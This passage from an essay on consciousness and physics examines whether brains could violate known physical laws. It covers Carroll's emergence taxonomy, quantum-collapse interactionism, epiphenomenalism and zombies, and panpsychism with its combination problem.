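The energies in brains are far below the limit. A sodium ion that enters a nerve cell gains about 0.07 electronvolts, less than a trillionth of the energies that physicists have tested. An undiscovered force that could push the electrons in a neuron would also affect electrons in colliders, so physicists would already have found it.

One might suspect that a brain is too crowded for results about a few particles to apply, so Carroll estimates how crowded it is. He takes the electron's *Compton wavelength*, about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ centimetres, as a standard length in particle physics. A brain has a volume of about 1,260 cubic centimetres and about $10^{27}$ particles, which gives

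$$\frac{10^{27}}{1260 / (2\times10^{-10})^3} \approx 6 \times 10^{-6}$$

particles per cube of that length, or one particle for every 160,000 cubes. By the standards of particle physics, the brain is almost empty.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder reaches a similar conclusion in her book *Existential Physics* (2022). She argues that, as far as anyone knows, the behaviour of large objects follows from that of their constituents. She had earlier described a possible loophole. Physicists get from small scales to large ones by calculating how the strengths of the forces change with scale, as they do for the Ising model. If such a calculation broke down at some scale, the strengths on one side would not determine those on the other. Nobody has found a real system in which this happens.

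### Has anyone tested the theory inside a brain?

Page (2020) observes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that we have almost no direct evidence about whether the Core Theory holds inside conscious beings. Physicists have tested it with colliding particles and simple materials, which as far as we know are not conscious.

Imagine physicists who live in a universe like Conway's Game of Life. The rules they know involve only nine cells at a time, so there are $2^9 = 512$ cases to check. They check all 512 in small grids, and the rules always hold. But suppose their universe has another rule that makes cells behave differently whenever a particular pattern of a million cells is present. Experiments on small grids would never reveal this rule.

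These physicists rule out laws like this because they assume *locality*, meaning that what a field does at a point depends only on the fields at that point and in its immediate neighbourhood. Carroll calls locality the most fundamental principle of quantum field theory. He concedes that existing data do not strictly exclude laws that take effect only in complex systems, but he thinks nobody would suspect such laws without a prior belief about consciousness.

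His case is stronger than Page's remark suggests, because physicists have also tested quantum mechanics on very large systems. It accounts for the properties of superconductors, in which huge numbers of electrons act together. Anyone who expects quantum mechanics to fail in brains has to say what a brain has that a superconductor lacks, and they can't answer "consciousness" unless we already know that consciousness moves particles.

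Carroll and Achyth Parola, in the paper whose test for a good higher-level description the glider passes, work out what such a failure would look like. They sort emergence by how the higher-level description relates to the lower-level one:

| Type | How the levels relate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The higher level leaves out detail but still predicts well, and the lower level needs no division into parts | The path of a thrown ball, from its quantum wave function |
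| 1, local | Each large thing consists of particular small things close together | A fluid, from molecules |
| 2, nonlocal | Large things depend on small things that are spread out | A mental state, from activity across a brain |
| 3, augmented | The higher level includes variables that the lower level does not fix | Consciousness, in theories like Chalmers's |

Types 0, 1 and 2 are weak emergence, and type 3 is close to strong emergence. To describe new physics in a brain, Carroll and Parola add a term to the rule for how a particle changes. In a simplified form, the state $a_i$ of particle $i$ changes according to

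$$a_i(t+\Delta t) = E_{\text{self}} + E_{\text{int}} + \sigma\,E_{\text{new}} .$$

Here $E_{\text{self}}$ is what the particle would do alone, $E_{\text{int}}$ is the effect of the particles it interacts with, and $E_{\text{new}}$ is an effect unknown to physics. The filter $\sigma$ depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero in a collider and could be nonzero in a brain. In type 2, $E_{\text{new}}$ depends only on the particles, while in type 3 it also depends on the extra variables.

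So even finding electrons in a brain deviating from the Core Theory would not prove strong emergence. The deviation might depend only on the arrangement of the particles, as in type 2. The known laws would then be incomplete, but someone who knew the full laws could still predict everything from the particles. The mind would only appear to act on matter, which Carroll and Parola call "counterfeit" downward causation.

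Carroll and Parola's classification fits Chalmers less well than they suggest. In type 3, the same physical state can go with different values of the extra variables, but Chalmers thinks that the state of a brain determines what its owner experiences, so by their definitions his view could count as type 2. They classify theories by whether lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones and how both change over time. This leaves out the question on which Chalmers and physicalists disagree, which is whether the link between brains and experiences is a definition, like that of magnetisation, or an additional law of nature.

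A type 3 theory would also have to be consistent with the rest of physics. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) takes up Carroll's challenge to say how a mind would change the equations. It finds that general relativity strengthens the old objection that an immaterial mind would violate the conservation of energy. Some philosophers had hoped that general relativity would remove this problem, because it makes energy harder to define. In the simplest case, a mind's influence would have to be the same everywhere and at all times, and therefore zero, though the difficulty may shrink in more complicated models. In *Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (2020), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent uses simple grids with random rules to explore how consciousness and matter could affect each other. His models show that one can write down laws for this interaction, but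 they provide no evidence that the laws are true.

George Ellis, who defends top-down causation, says that physics provides necessary but not sufficient conditions for what people do. As with his example of the computer, this is true of the laws alone. If "physics" also includes the complete state of the brain and its surroundings, the claim conflicts with the Core Theory, and Ellis would need evidence of a deviation from it. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* lists Carroll and Hossenfelder among physicists who think that only interactions between particles really happen. This misrepresents Carroll, who holds that conscious states are real and help to cause what people do, and denies only that they change the equations.

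### Could the mind act through quantum chance?

Chalmers thinks that quantum mechanics may allow the mind to affect the physical world. In the textbook theory, a wave function normally changes smoothly, but a measurement makes it *collapse* at random to one of the possible outcomes. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. Chalmers suggests that a measurement could be an observation by a conscious being, so that experience causes the collapse. (In Penrose's theory, gravity causes it.) Chalmers finds it ironic that philosophers reject interactionism because they think physics excludes it, while physicists reject this interpretation of quantum mechanics because it is dualistic.

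But the known laws fix the probabilities of quantum outcomes. Suppose that a quantum event in your brain has an even chance of making you pull your hand away from a flame. If pain made you pull away every time by controlling that event, then twenty burns would produce twenty withdrawals, which should happen by chance in only one of $2^{20}$, or about a million, such series. Such reliable control by experience would violate the known laws, just as a new force would. If experience left the probabilities unchanged, it would bring about an outcome without influencing which one, so pain would not make you any more likely to pull your hand away. Chalmers thinks this objection has some force, and says that a defender could either accept the violation or accept that experience plays only a random causal role.

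### Experience without effects

Epiphenomenalists avoid these problems because, in their view, experiences cause nothing, so every prediction of the Core Theory remains true. Kim's exclusion argument would lead us to expect this loss of causal power.

A *philosophical zombie* is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Since it has the same brain, it behaves just as the person does and even insists that it is conscious. Chalmers thinks the psychophysical laws of our world rule zombies out. But he finds them conceivable, infers that they could exist in a world with other laws, and concludes that experience is not physical.

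Carroll replies that we can also conceive of a purely physical world whose inhabitants are conscious simply because of what their matter does. If such a world is possible, then anything physically identical to a conscious person is conscious, and zombies are impossible. *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* (Carroll, 2021) notes that he learned while editing that several philosophers had already made this argument, so he shifted the published paper's focus towards the laws of physics. He admits that neither the zombie argument nor his reply is likely to convert anyone. Conceivability cannot settle the question, because each side finds a different thing conceivable.

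Carroll also objects that an experience without effects is not what we mean by consciousness. If experience had no effects, he says, a person would be a zombie carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff". The physical person could never look inside the box, because what they found would affect what they said and did.

Chalmers answers that the experience of red is part of your belief that you are seeing red, so it does not need to cause that belief the way an object in a box causes your belief about it when you look inside. But he grants that epiphenomenalism makes the match between experiences and reports look like luck. Under different psychophysical laws, people could scream, clutch their burned hands and complain of agony while feeling pleasure, and natural selection could not correct the mismatch.

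The American psychologist William James used this kind of match to argue that experience must have effects. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) concludes, with significant but not overwhelming confidence, that there are new laws of motion associated with consciousness. It also mentions a proposal to look for deviations from quantum theory on a quantum computer. Such an experiment could support interactionism, which so far rests on arguments about experience and not on any laboratory anomaly.

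Epiphenomenalism, by contrast, is almost impossible to test. *Quanta and Qualia* (2016) points out that if a physical theory that never mentions consciousness completely describes how a system behaves, then the system will behave the same way whatever its consciousness is like. Suppose one proposed psychophysical law implies that bees feel pain, another implies that they do not, and neither changes the physics. Bees would behave the same way under either law, and even human subjects would give the same reports under laws that assigned them different experiences.

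### Experience at the bottom

Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, thinks strong emergence of experience makes no sense. In a 2006 paper he argued that when one thing emerges from another, something about the lower level must account for it, as the motion of molecules accounts for liquidity. If matter were wholly non-experiential, nothing about it could account for experience, and the emergence would be *brute*, meaning it had no explanation. Strawson thinks this is impossible. He also thinks people are entirely physical and certainly have experiences, so he concludes that experience must already be present in the basic constituents of matter.

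Chalmers can answer that basic laws, such as Newton's law of gravitation, never have a deeper explanation. But Newton's law is simple and covers all masses, whereas a psychophysical law might have had nothing to apply to until brains evolved. It is reasonable to find that strange, but this doesn't show that such a law is impossible.

The philosopher Philip Goff defends panpsychism with an idea that Bertrand Russell published in 1927. Physicists describe what mass and charge do, but not what they are in themselves. Goff suggests that mass and charge are forms of experience. His book *Galileo's Error* traces the problem of consciousness to the origins of modern science. As Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?* recounts, Galileo held that colours, tastes and smells exist only in the minds of perceivers, and he described the rest of nature with mathematics,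 which would explain why the mathematics does not contain them.

Carroll and Hossenfelder both object that electrons with an inner life would behave differently from the electrons we observe. If an electron could be happy or sad as well as spin up or spin down, it would have four possible states instead of two. The innermost shell of an atom holds two electrons because electrons have two spin states, so it would then hold four. Beryllium, which has four electrons, would be an inert gas like helium instead of a metal. Collisions between particles would also have different results. Therefore, if electrons have experiences, those experiences cannot vary independently of the properties that physicists already know.

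Most panpsychists can accept this. Goff, in *What physicists get wrong about consciousness*, presents panpsychism as an interpretation of physics, not a rival to it. If mass and charge are forms of experience, electrons have no additional states. Goff (2021), in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll*, reports Carroll's concession that consciousness would then underlie our behaviour as hardware underlies a computer's. This gives experience more of a role than epiphenomenalism does. But the same program can run on different hardware, and a world with the same equations but a different inner nature would contain the same behaviour, so we could not use physics to determine which of these worlds is ours.

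### The combination problem

The main difficulty for panpsychism is to explain how the tiny experiences of particles add up to the experience of a person. James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, and however close they stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. In the same way, $10^{27}$ particles might have $10^{27}$ separate simple experiences and no shared one. Yet when you watch a film, you see the pictures and hear the music together, as one subject. Chalmers considers this *combination problem* easily the most serious problem for panpsychism, because we understand how physical parts make up physical wholes but have almost no idea how experiences could make up other experiences.

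The combination problem threatens panpsychism's advantage over Broad's view. If a new basic law is needed to turn the experiences of particles into those of people, then human experience is strongly emergent, and Strawson's complaint about brute emergence applies to it too. A panpsychist needs to show that an ideal reasoner who knew what the particles experience could deduce what the person experiences.

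*Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) draws on quantum mechanics. (*Panprotopsychists* think that particles have properties that are not experiences but can combine into them.) Two particles can be *entangled*, for example so that their spins are always opposite although neither spin has a definite direction of its own. The state of the pair then includes more than the separate states of the two particles. The pair is therefore more than a collection of parts, and a unified mind seems to require a whole of this kind. But particles in the brain also become entangled with the surrounding air and blood, so entanglement alone does not explain why the boundary of a mind falls where it does. Physicists also understand how the state of an entangled pair relates to its parts, but they cannot work out from this what the pair would experience.

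In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) proposes that the universe as a whole has mental properties, which explain why it follows laws. He argues against Carroll that this requires no change to those laws. Such a view does not have to explain how small minds combine into large ones, but it does have to explain how one cosmic mind could give rise to many separate people.

### Where Anderson's essay leaves them

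All these parties can accept most of "More Is Different". Carroll agrees that everything obeys the same laws and that higher levels need their own concepts. An epiphenomenalist can agree, because on that view the particles in a brain obey the same physical laws as particles elsewhere, and the psychophysical laws concern something the essay does not discuss. Panpsychists accept the equations of physics and disagree with Carroll only about what they describe. All of them can reject the constructionist hypothesis, since none expects to calculate a mind from the standard model.

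Interactionists have to read Anderson's essay more loosely. They can say that a law linking experience with the motion of particles is fundamental and holds everywhere, but makes a difference only where there are minds. People and rocks would then obey the same laws, as Anderson thought. But he also wrote that, except under extreme conditions, scientists feel they know these laws pretty well, and interactionists must deny that scientists know them well in the ordinary conditions inside the brain. Anderson presented this knowledge as something nearly all working scientists assume, and the molecules, crystals and superconductors in his essay do not test that assumption in a living brain.
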